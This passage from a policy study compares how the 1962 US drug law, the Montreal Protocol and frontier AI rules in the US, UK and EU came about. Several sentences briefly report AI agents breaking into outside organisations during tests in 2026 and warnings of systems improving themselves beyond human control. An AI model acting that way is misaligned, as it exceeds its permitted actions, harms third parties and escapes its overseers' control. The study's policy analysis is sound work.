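The 1962 case is only weak evidence that a strong factor can compensate for a weak one. Kefauver already had a draft, and public alarm made the legislature more willing to act. By October every factor was strong, so the additive, multiplicative and weakest-factor models would all have predicted a law.

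The months before July are more informative. Doctors had confirmed the danger and Kefauver's bill was pending, but it was losing support while most of the public knew nothing about thalidomide. This fits the models in which one weak factor limits the effect of the others. However, this is a single case, and some opponents objected to the bill for reasons unrelated to thalidomide.

Substitution did occur within the 1962 drug bill, because evidence and anger about thalidomide, an unsafe drug, helped pass a rule about ineffective drugs, for which thalidomide provided no evidence. A focusing event can therefore help a proposal more than the facts of the event justify, provided the proposal is already in the bill.

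### The ozone hypothesis and a treaty without controls

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable and non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and electronics. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that this stability was a danger. CFCs do not break down in the lower atmosphere, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where radiation splits them and releases chlorine. The chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer would reach the ground.

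Consumers and companies responded faster than Congress. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, other large companies followed, and Oregon banned CFC aerosols. Federal agencies then moved to end non-essential aerosol uses nationwide. Congress also lowered the standard of proof, as the former chief American negotiator told the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick, 2005). From 1977, the Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the stratosphere and endanger health, without having to prove that damage had happened.

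Pressure for further regulation then faded. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of the chemical company DuPont, describes how the EPA proposed extending its rules beyond aerosols in 1980, after the National Academy of Sciences predicted a 16 per cent loss of ozone. By 1983 the academy had lowered its estimate to between 2 and 4 per cent. The public had lost interest once CFCs disappeared from spray cans, and the new Reagan administration had little sympathy for more regulation.

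In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* notes that the convention disappointed many people because it provided for research, cooperation and monitoring but did not control any chemicals.

### How much scientists had verified at signing

Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their station in Antarctica had fallen about 40 per cent below its 1960s level. No model had predicted such a collapse. Benedick told the Senate that American and Japanese satellites had not signalled it because their software rejected readings that low as errors. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the image of a "hole" attracted attention in a way a declining trend never could have.

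In August 1987, a month before the signing, *Complex Mission Set To Probe Origins of Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Zurer, 1987) reported that atmospheric scientists were divided over the cause. One group thought chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone, while the other thought changes in air circulation were moving ozone-poor air into the region. Robert Watson of NASA, the American space agency, told Zurer, "We don't know if it's chemistry, we don't know if it's dynamics." Some later histories nevertheless treat the cause as settled from 1985. *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (National Security Archive, 2024), for instance, attributes to the 1985 report the finding that CFCs "were to blame".

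The chemical theory was already the stronger of the two. A third theory blamed solar activity and predicted high levels of nitrogen oxides, but an expedition in 1986 had eliminated it by finding unusually low levels of nitrogen dioxide. Expedition members also measured chlorine monoxide, a sign that chlorine is attacking ozone, at 50 to 200 times the concentration usually found over North America. But the group that reported this figure had recently revised another of its measurements, and critics doubted the chlorine result as well.

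More evidence arrived around the time of the signing on 16 September. JPL's *Chlorine Linked to Annual Depletion of Atmospheric Ozone* (1987) announced findings on 10 September that strengthened the case against chlorine. On the day of the signing, a research aircraft over Antarctica recorded ozone falling where chlorine monoxide rose, a pattern that had barely appeared in NOAA data from 23 August. Scientists released the expedition's first results two weeks after the signing and called them provisional, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Antarctica’s Ozone Shield Shrinks to Thinnest Ever*.

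Evidence of damage elsewhere was even weaker. Benedick recalls that thirty years of measurements had not shown a statistically significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people in rich countries live. At existing emission levels, the models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years.

The main confirmation came in March 1988 from the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of more than 100 scientists who reanalysed nearly all the available data. It concluded that the weight of evidence "strongly indicates" that man-made chlorine was primarily responsible for the Antarctic losses. It also found that ozone over much of the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3.0 per cent between 1969 and 1986. Benedick remembers the report as implicating CFCs beyond dispute, but the panel wrote only that the northern losses "may be due wholly, or in part" to CFCs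 and other gases. By May, when the Antarctic researchers met to present their full findings, Physics Today's *Ozone Depletion at the Poles* could report that the data left no doubt about the role of CFCs.

Writers still disagree about whether there was a scientific consensus in 1987. Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011) says there was a solid one, while Benedick says the case for controls rested on "unproven scientific theories". The two claims can be reconciled. About 150 scientists from several countries had given governments a shared account of the risk in a joint assessment, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, but they had not shown that the predicted damage was happening.

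### A text that allowed for error

The protocol's terms suited this state of knowledge. Its preamble calls the controls "precautionary measures". Under the text in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), countries first had to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998. Developing countries with low consumption could delay each step by ten years.

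Expert panels had to review the evidence in 1990 and at least every four years from then on. A two-thirds majority representing two thirds of consumption could cancel the final cut if the danger proved smaller than governments feared. If the danger proved greater, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of consumption could order deeper cuts that would bind every party. A government that doubted the science was therefore accepting a schedule it might be able to change, which is much easier than accepting a permanent ban. The treaty bound states, not companies, so each government still had to impose the limits through its own law.

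Opposition was nevertheless strong. Benedick names the European Community as the main opponent and says that it relied on data from a few large producers. Company executives sat on official delegations, and the Americans once found an official Community instruction on the letterhead of the French producer Atochem. Late in the talks, opponents within the US administration tried to reverse the American position by claiming that hats and sunglasses would solve the problem. The ridicule that followed helped bring the matter to President Reagan, who personally decided in favour of strong controls.

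### Did substitutes make the treaty possible?

The dates do not support the common explanation that governments could agree on the ozone treaty because industry, and DuPont in particular, already had affordable replacements for CFCs. Grist quotes a version of this explanation, which gives less credit to scientists or to Reagan, from the communication scholar Matthew Nisbet, who wrote in 2011 that "technological alternatives were already available".

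| Date | DuPont and the substitutes | Controls on CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| 1976–1980 | Identifies HFC-134a as a replacement and patents a way to make it; reports in 1979 that alternatives need ten years of research and would cost at least twice as much | The United States restricts CFCs in aerosols |
| About 1980–81 | Stops its research on alternatives | The threat of wider American rules recedes |
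| September 1986 | Accepts international limits on the growth of CFCs | Formal talks begin in December |
| September 1987 | Still has no proven substitute for any major use | The protocol requires a 50 per cent cut |
| March 1988 | Announces that it will stop making CFCs; substitutes for refrigeration are at least five years away | The Ozone Trends Panel reports |
| June 1990 | Has filed 20 patents on HFC refrigerants by the end of 1989 | London revisions require a total phase-out by 2000 |
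| 1991 | Introduces its first HFC refrigerant blends | |

Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, argues in a letter published in Grist that the crucial advances all came after governments had decided on the 50 per cent cut and were motivated by the threat of regulation. When the EPA asked DuPont about alternatives in mid-1986, the company repeated what it had said in 1979, because it had done no research in between. American producers had accepted something like a freeze, but Parson says they "screamed bloody murder" at the larger cut.

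A blog post, *Lost in Ozone Again* (2011), calls Parson's claims greatly overstated. It cites the early work on HFC-134a, more than 20 patent applications from just before and after the signing, and a DuPont manager's remark in 1988 about a billion-pound market. These facts fit Parson's account, since he agrees that chemists had identified plausible molecules in the 1970s. The two accounts differ on how close such molecules were to becoming products. Six months after the signing, HFC-134a still faced at least five years of safety tests, according to *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* in the Los Angeles Times. Another promising DuPont substitute, a solvent for electronics, had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals.

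Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had a commercial reason to accept regulation in 1986. Ordinary CFCs earned the company little, because the loss of the aerosol market had left the industry with too much capacity. Substitutes offered higher profits, but DuPont expected them to sell for five to ten times the price, so customers would switch only if governments restricted CFCs. The company also feared stricter American rules and preferred an international agreement.

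DuPont's managers denied that money drove them and said they had followed the science. The events of March 1988 partly support their account. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that the company's chairman had declined to stop production, citing the lack of evidence, only three weeks before the company reversed itself. The reversal came the week after the Ozone Trends Panel announced its findings. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that the choice made in 1986 had already settled DuPont's direction. Profit could explain that direction, and the new evidence could explain the timing.

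Parson traces the strongest version of the story, in which DuPont had made a secret breakthrough, to a 1993 paper that relied on interviews with executives at ICI, a British competitor. This is probably the article on Britain's response that Maxwell co-wrote in the same journal that year. In Maxwell's later article with Briscoe, the breakthrough appears only as a fear among European producers.

Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, finds that the protocol increased research on alternatives. An earlier version of the paper compared CFC substitutes with molecules that have similar uses but no connection to ozone. After the signing, patents on the substitutes rose by 400 per cent and scientific articles by 500 per cent relative to the comparison molecules. The comparison shows that much of the work remained to be done when the treaty was signed, but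 it can't fully separate the treaty's effect from that of the discoveries of 1988, which followed within months and also gave companies a reason to invest.

Substitutes were therefore not the main reason for the treaty, although the prospect of them helped. Parson acknowledges that many listeners at the 1986 workshop took DuPont's old message as a sign that alternatives were feasible with time and money. The solution available in 1987 was a gradual schedule, and candidate substitutes made it believable.

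### Acting on partial proof

The Montreal Protocol is better evidence than the drug law that strong readiness factors can make up for a weak one. Scientists had only partly verified the danger, but concern in the United States, Reagan's support and an adjustable text were enough to secure the treaty. Because scientists already had considerable evidence, the case cannot show that other strong factors would make up for having none.

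A defender of the weakest-factor model could also argue that partial proof produced partial controls. Governments adopted no limits in March 1985, a 50 per cent cut in 1987 and, after scientists had confirmed the cause of the ozone hole, a complete phase-out in 1990. This pattern gives the model some support, but by 1990 DuPont had also changed sides and rich countries had agreed to a fund for poorer ones, so better evidence was only one of several changes. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary. Since they also describe the science of the hole as uncertain when the treaty was signed, their view best fits the threshold model, with a threshold for science well below proof.

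### The four factors at the moment of decision

| Factor | Drug amendments, October 1962 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific verification | Strong on thalidomide's harm and its cause; thalidomide gave no evidence about ineffective drugs | Partial: a shared assessment of the risk, growing evidence against chlorine in Antarctica, and no clear losses over the middle latitudes |
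| Public concern | High after the July reports, with a recent scandal close to home | Considerable in the United States, where the hole had revived an old worry; slight in many other countries |
| Available solution | A complete text that grew out of a bill older than the scandal | A complete text with gradual cuts and scheduled reviews; candidate substitutes, but no proven ones for major uses |
| Political receptivity | High: sponsors in both chambers were advancing a bill that had been losing momentum before July | Mixed but sufficient: Reagan in favour, American industry willing to accept a freeze but not a 50 per cent cut, and European governments reluctant |

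## The United States and Britain from 2023: voluntary commitments and a promised bill

Advocates of frontier AI rules had no bill or convention ready in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and politicians in Washington and London began to ask about the dangers of advanced AI. By contrast, Kefauver had a bill when the thalidomide scandal broke, and the ozone negotiators had a convention to build on. In the two years after ChatGPT's release, both governments obtained promises from developers and founded institutes to test their models, but neither passed a law that bound the developers.

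### Proposals before ChatGPT

In 2016, the lawyer Matthew Scherer published one of the fullest early plans for regulating AI, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*. He wanted Congress to create an agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Developers could still sell an uncertified system, but they would be strictly liable for any harm it caused, so a victim would not have to prove negligence. Makers of certified systems would face only limited liability. The plan relied on the threat of lawsuits instead of the ban that a licensing law would impose. Scherer left the hardest work, including defining AI, to the agency.

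Ryan Calo also proposed a federal robotics commission in 2014, and Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) proposed requiring official approval before companies could sell some algorithms. In Congress, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019 would have made companies assess automated decisions for bias and privacy problems, but it never passed. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, published in October 2022, also addressed bias and privacy but had no legal force.

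Most of this work concerned software that makes decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. By 2022 legislators could find draft language for rules against discrimination, but very little beyond academic articles on general-purpose models with dangerous abilities that their developers had not foreseen.

### From the pause letter to a licensing plan

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. No leading developer announced a pause, and no government imposed one.

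On 16 May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for AI regulation. He proposed a new agency that would license models above a certain capability level and could withdraw the licence if a developer broke safety standards. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, preferred rules for particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency.

Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did the prominent researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement proposed no policy, which made it easy to sign, and it included no test results or measurements. It showed that well-informed people were afraid, which is useful evidence but falls well short of scientific verification.

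In July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, supplied much of the missing detail. Their group included researchers at universities and think tanks as well as staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that self-regulation would probably not be enough and proposed three building blocks:

- a process for setting safety standards and updating them quickly;
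- registration and reporting, so that regulators could see what developers were doing;
- a means of enforcing the standards, such as a supervisor with power to impose penalties, or licences for releasing and perhaps for developing a model.

They also suggested a first set of standards. A developer would assess a model's dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine it, base the release decision on the results, and repeat the assessment if new information emerged.

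Eight months after ChatGPT's release, the paper by Anderljung and colleagues was one of the most detailed proposals available, but it was an outline that rested partly on forecasts. They wrote that models then in use did not yet appear capable of severely threatening public safety, but they wanted regulators to assume that the next generation might be. They acknowledged that their definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for a legal text, and suggested the amount of computation used in training as a rough starting point.

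### Promises in July, a framework in September

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to have their models tested by staff and outsiders before release, protect unreleased models from theft, share information about risks, and publish reports on what their models could do. Several promises applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered much the same issues. Eight more companies joined in September.

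In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for such a law. An independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models, and people harmed by AI would be able to sue. Bipartisan support gave the plan some weight, but it was a short list of principles and would have needed much more drafting. Meanwhile, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held private forums with executives, researchers and campaigners. The roadmap that he and three colleagues published in May 2024 called for large sums for research and left any rules to Senate committees.

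### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it directed federal agencies, because a president needs statutory authority to impose new duties on private companies. Its one binding requirement for developers of frontier models was to report to the Department of Commerce.

The reporting duty initially applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual arithmetic steps), and to any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10²³. No publicly known model had reached the higher threshold when Biden signed the order. Developers had to report their training plans, their measures against theft, and the results of safety tests in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those clusters too.

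The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government collect information from companies to judge whether industry can meet national defence needs. By using an existing statute, Biden avoided a vote in Congress. But a power to collect information can't support much more than reporting, and nothing in the order allowed officials to refuse a licence or stop a training run. Critics objected even to the reporting, saying that Congress had written the act to mobilise industry and did not have AI safety in mind.

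In September 2024, Commerce proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports but never finished it. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. A president can issue or revoke an executive order without going through the veto points in Congress, whereas repealing a statute would have required a vote in both chambers.

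### Bletchley and the testing institutes

Two days after Biden signed the order, the British prime minister Rishi Sunak opened a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models but created no legal duties.

The summit's most lasting result was the AI Safety Institute, which the British government built from a task force it had set up earlier that year. Sunak had argued a week before the summit that Britain should not rush to regulate, because it could not write sensible laws for something it did not yet understand. The institute was supposed to provide that understanding. Leading developers agreed that governments could test their models before release, but no law required them to cooperate. The United States announced its own institute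 during the summit.

### Did the voluntary commitments use up the window?

Voluntary commitments are a half-measure that can close a policy window, because legislators who were never keen on a bill can say the promises deserve a chance to work. The White House used them again in September 2026, when six companies signed an accord.

The events of 2023 give this argument only limited support. Legislative work continued after the July commitments. Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework seven weeks later, and the executive order followed in October. Congress would have struggled to pass a licensing law in any case. The House had no speaker for most of October, and although most Americans told pollsters they worried about AI, few ranked it among the country's main problems. The commitments probably made it easier to wait, but there is little sign that they displaced a bill that was ready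 to pass.

The opposing view is that voluntary commitments let companies try out a practice and officials learn what is feasible, so that a later law can require what most of the industry already does. The executive order's demand for test results did resemble the July promises. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies pledged to assess risks throughout a model's life, define thresholds for intolerable risk, and explain how they would stay below them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper by people from industry, academia and civil society, cited press reports that Britain's new Labour government meant to make such promises legally binding.

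The same paper warned that not all of the voluntary commitments would translate easily into law. Companies can easily promise to set a threshold for intolerable risk when each chooses its own. A statute has to specify who approves the threshold and what happens when a company crosses it, and the companies that signed the promise may well disagree about both. The commitments can therefore serve as a prototype for part of a law, but legislators would still have to draft the most contested provisions.

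### Leicht on a window too small for its ambitions

By December 2024, California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill, and Trump had won the presidential election. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) concluded that the policy window ChatGPT had opened was too small for what advocates tried to pass. He thought comprehensive safety legislation by 2028 was not obviously much more likely than if they had never tried.

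Leicht's main explanation is timing. The window opened before the most harmful capabilities had appeared, so advocates had to ask for rules on systems that did not yet exist. Leicht thinks the evidence for the risks was strong but that this approach had two problems. First, advocates had to describe vivid dangers to justify a restrictive law, and listeners tended to forget the qualifications. Some policymakers came to see AI-assisted biological weapons as a much more urgent threat than the evidence later supported, and the advocates lost credibility. Second, the rules would have brought immediate paperwork and expense in order to prevent disasters that might never have happened, which made them unattractive to politicians.

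Early campaigns also led opponents to organise. According to Leicht, critics of SB 1047 kept opposing the bill even after substantial concessions, and they will mobilise faster next time because they now know one another. Support from leading developers also caused difficulty for safety advocates, because it let opponents describe testing requirements as a plan by big companies to shut out small ones.

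Leicht would have used the window to build institutions. The testing institutes faced little resistance, built expertise, and could make credible recommendations when the next window opened. He concedes that his advice assumes fairly gradual progress, with medium-sized harms arriving early enough to serve as warnings. Someone who expected a sudden jump to very dangerous systems, or who thought 2023 was the only chance, should have pushed harder.

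Later events support much of this. Harms did become visible in 2026, when AI agents broke into outside organisations during tests, and many more politicians then asked for rules. But the institutes were less secure than Leicht hoped. The Trump administration for a time barred testing bodies outside the United States from the most advanced American models, and the British institute resumed testing only in the autumn, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported. If an institute has no legal right of access, another government can stop it from using its expertise for months. Leicht's claim that early advocacy strengthened the opposition is also hard to check, because companies facing heavy obligations would probably have organised against them whenever rules were proposed.

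### Britain's promised bill

Labour won a large majority in the July 2024 election with a manifesto that promised binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In that month's King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, the new government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation but named no AI bill.

Press reports in the following weeks suggested that the bill would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said in November 2024 that legislation would come within a year. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. By June, Kyle was planning a wider bill, which would also cover copyright, for the next session of Parliament. The institute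 meanwhile changed its name to the AI Security Institute and kept testing models under voluntary arrangements.

This sequence fits Øvald's distinction between a commitment to act and a finished proposal. Labour had promised a rule without saying what it would require, so each delay gave people a chance to redesign it. The Tony Blair Institute paper had already recorded disagreement over which risks mattered most and how soon to create a new regulator. Its contributors also advised the government not to rush, which was reasonable for drafting but gave ministers another reason not to act while they had the chance.

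When the next session opened in May 2026, the King's Speech carried over a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. A week later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that the government's approach consisted of the institute, a larger industry of private AI testers, and regulation "at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief. Under point-of-use regulation, a medical regulator, for example, oversees AI in medicine, but no regulator oversees the training of the model itself. In a July exchange recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a peer objected that the institute had no power to compel companies to do anything, and the minister replied that the government would legislate where it needed to.

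The British government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A government spokesperson said only that ministers should not assume the existing framework "will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026).

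Narayan then told the Labour conference that he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could escape human control (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He said that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil suit from the owners, but no rule forbids the training. Even a ban on training in Britain would not affect models that American companies train in the United States and sell in Britain.

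### A clause in the cyber bill

On 12 October Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said his announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*. A week later the government tabled an AI amendment to the cyber bill, then in the House of Lords.

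Accounts of the amendment differ. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) warned that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refused. On her reading, the bill would cover a developer as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre relied on its model. Miller, whose company HelmGuard builds defences for AI agents, thought the clause barely touched the problem. In *Cyber security*, he described a power to gather information after people lose oversight or control of an agent, while reports of near misses stay voluntary. The minister could not immediately give an MP an example of an incident that the clause would cover, and offered to reply by letter.

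Both descriptions may be fair, since a clause can give wide powers in a narrow set of circumstances. Much also depends on later regulations and a consultation with industry, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says will follow. The government rejected a stronger "kill switch" amendment from the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, the government's reason was that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere.

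On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British safeguards. Among other gaps, there was no legal right of access to models, no independent checking of developers' safety claims, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop dangerous work. The committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session and a regulator separate from the institute, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Labour MPs hold most of the committee's seats, so the government now faced pressure from its own MPs.

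Ten days later a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, to take services offline. On 30 November Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, drew on a letter from the AI Security Institute when he told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a "tipping point" at which systems could improve themselves without human control. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the institute had found that the length of cyber task AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 it was doubling in less than five.

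Burnham's remedies were a cabinet committee with himself as chair and an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. He asked but did not require companies to be transparent, and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluations, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. At the start of December, ITPro still described the cyber bill as upcoming, and the government had published no frontier AI bill.

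### Why testing capacity did not produce a rule

Britain had one of the best-equipped testing bodies in the world. Its governing party had promised a law and had a large enough majority that no opposition party could have blocked it in the Commons. The reasons no law followed therefore lie mostly in what ministers wanted.

One reason is that ministers could point to the institute whenever someone asked for a law. In both May and July 2026 they cited it as evidence that the government was acting responsibly. The obvious weakness in this argument is that the institute can find a danger but can't require a developer to act on it. The point-of-use approach has a similar gap. Sector regulators oversee how customers use a model, but the harm in the agent break-ins of 2026 happened while developers were testing their models, before any customer used them.

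The institute's position may even have discouraged legislation. It relied on companies for access, and contributors to the Tony Blair Institute paper feared that regulatory powers would damage companies' trust in it. They proposed leaving enforcement to another body, as the Commons committee also recommended in 2026. Separating the roles would make the conflict between testing and regulating manageable, but only if the government was prepared to create a regulator.

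Dependence on American companies probably mattered more. Britain has no leading developer of general-purpose models, so a strict rule would fall almost entirely on foreign firms, which could release their products in Britain late or not at all. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the European Union. These figures can't show how a frontier law would affect releases, because Britain had no such law when developers held models back. The rate was also only modestly higher in the European Union, whose AI Act does bind developers. Still, the Guardian's account of the 2025 delay suggests that ministers took Washington's views seriously. In October 2026, Narayan drew the opposite conclusion from such dependence, saying that a state without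 meaningful control over the technology it depends on had a problem of "democratic power".

The other limit was Burnham's attention. He took office with domestic priorities, and the Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, described AI as a "largely peripheral" issue for him at first. He changed course after the institute's letter and an attack on a department that millions of people rely on. Investigators had not yet determined AI's role in the attack. As Leicht had predicted, advice from an established institution was influential when a policy window opened, but it led to a diplomatic plan before a domestic law.

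The British case therefore suggests that strong scientific verification cannot make up for weak political receptivity. The narrow amendment in October also supports this, since it came only after ministers had become more willing to act, and it went into a bill already before Parliament.

### The four factors in each country

Neither country had a single decisive vote, so the table lists the moments when a government had the best chance to choose a binding rule.

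| Factor | United States, autumn 2023 | Britain, July 2024 | Britain, start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific verification | Weak: expert warnings and forecasts, with little independent testing | Limited: the institute had begun testing, but current models seemed to pose only modest risks | Strong on the growth of cyber capabilities; less certain on how soon AI could improve itself without people |
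| Public concern | A majority worried, but few people treated AI as a priority | Some worry, but AI was a minor issue in the election | Widespread worry, and more attention after the attack on the benefits department; its rank among voters' priorities unclear |
| Available solution | Outlines of a licensing law without legal text; a reporting duty ready for use under an existing statute | Voluntary commitments to build on, but no published bill | A narrow clause on AI incidents in the cyber bill; a detailed list of gaps, but no text for a frontier bill |
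| Political receptivity | A president willing to act alone and a few interested senators; no sign of a majority for licensing in Congress | Favourable on paper: a manifesto promise and a large majority, but no bill in the King's Speech | Mixed: willing to take powers over incidents, but relying on voluntary testing and an international agreement for frontier developers |

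## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

When ChatGPT appeared, the European Union already had an AI bill halfway through its legislature, while neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had one that far along. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed the AI Act in April 2021. To become law, it needed the agreement of the elected European Parliament and the Council, in which the 27 national governments vote. In December 2023, negotiators settled on a text with a chapter of binding rules for frontier models, which the Commission's proposal had lacked.

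### A law about uses

The 2021 proposal regulated AI based on its use. It banned a few practices, imposed strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and required chatbots to identify themselves. A general-purpose model, which can both draft contracts and write software, did not fit these categories. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the finished law, links the later addition of such models to the rapid spread of generative AI.

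Governments had already been working on rules for general-purpose AI for about a year when ChatGPT was released. The Council adopted its version of the bill on 6 December 2022, six days after the release. Its section on general-purpose AI extended the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses, but left the Commission to work out the details later.

Parliament had more time to react. In June 2023 it voted 499 to 28 for a text that covered "foundation models", meaning large models that other companies can adapt to many tasks. Providers of any foundation model, whatever its size, would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts, document the model and register it in an EU database. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules, says the EU "scrambled" in 2023 to cover generative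 models. That description fits Parliament's text well but the Council's less so.

### Three governments object

Negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the final wording of EU laws in closed meetings called trilogues. By autumn 2023 they were moving towards a tiered system, with heavier duties for the most powerful models. In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against it.

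Euractiv (2023) reported that France, Germany and Italy wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no sanctions at first. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, a code would bind large and small providers once they had signed it. Developers would also publish model cards, which describe how a model works and what its limits are. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the three governments opposed any statutory regulation of foundation models and did not want to introduce "untested norms".

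They mainly argued that risks come from the way people apply AI, so the law should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. This was consistent with the 2021 proposal. The argument's weakness is that a company building a hiring tool on someone else's model can't see how the developer trained the model, and usually can't fix a dangerous ability in it. Some dangers, such as help with making weapons, also aren't specific to any one product.

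Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which were developing foundation models, also contributed to the paper by pressing their governments for lighter rules. On 28 November, AI experts responded with a letter warning the German government that excluding foundation models from the law would be a historic failure.

France, Germany and Italy were one government short of a veto. To block a law in the Council, at least four governments representing more than 35 per cent of the EU's population must oppose it. These three represent about 47 per cent, so the fourth could have been a country of any size.

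### The compromise

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. Every provider of a general-purpose model would have to:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give companies that build on the model information about its abilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used in training.

Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The term covers large-scale harm from the most capable models, including help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Under Article 55 of the Act, these providers must also:

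- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, a new enforcement body inside the Commission, without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. The European Commission can change this figure, and it can designate a model below the threshold whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model at this threshold cost tens of millions of euros and that only "a handful of companies" developed models with systemic risk.

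Parliament got statutory duties backed by fines, while the three governments got a threshold that no European model was publicly known to exceed. Much of the governments' code of conduct also became a voluntary "code of practice" that companies could follow to show compliance. But a company that doesn't follow the code still has to obey the Act, whereas under the joint paper it would have had no obligations. All 27 governments approved the text in February 2024.

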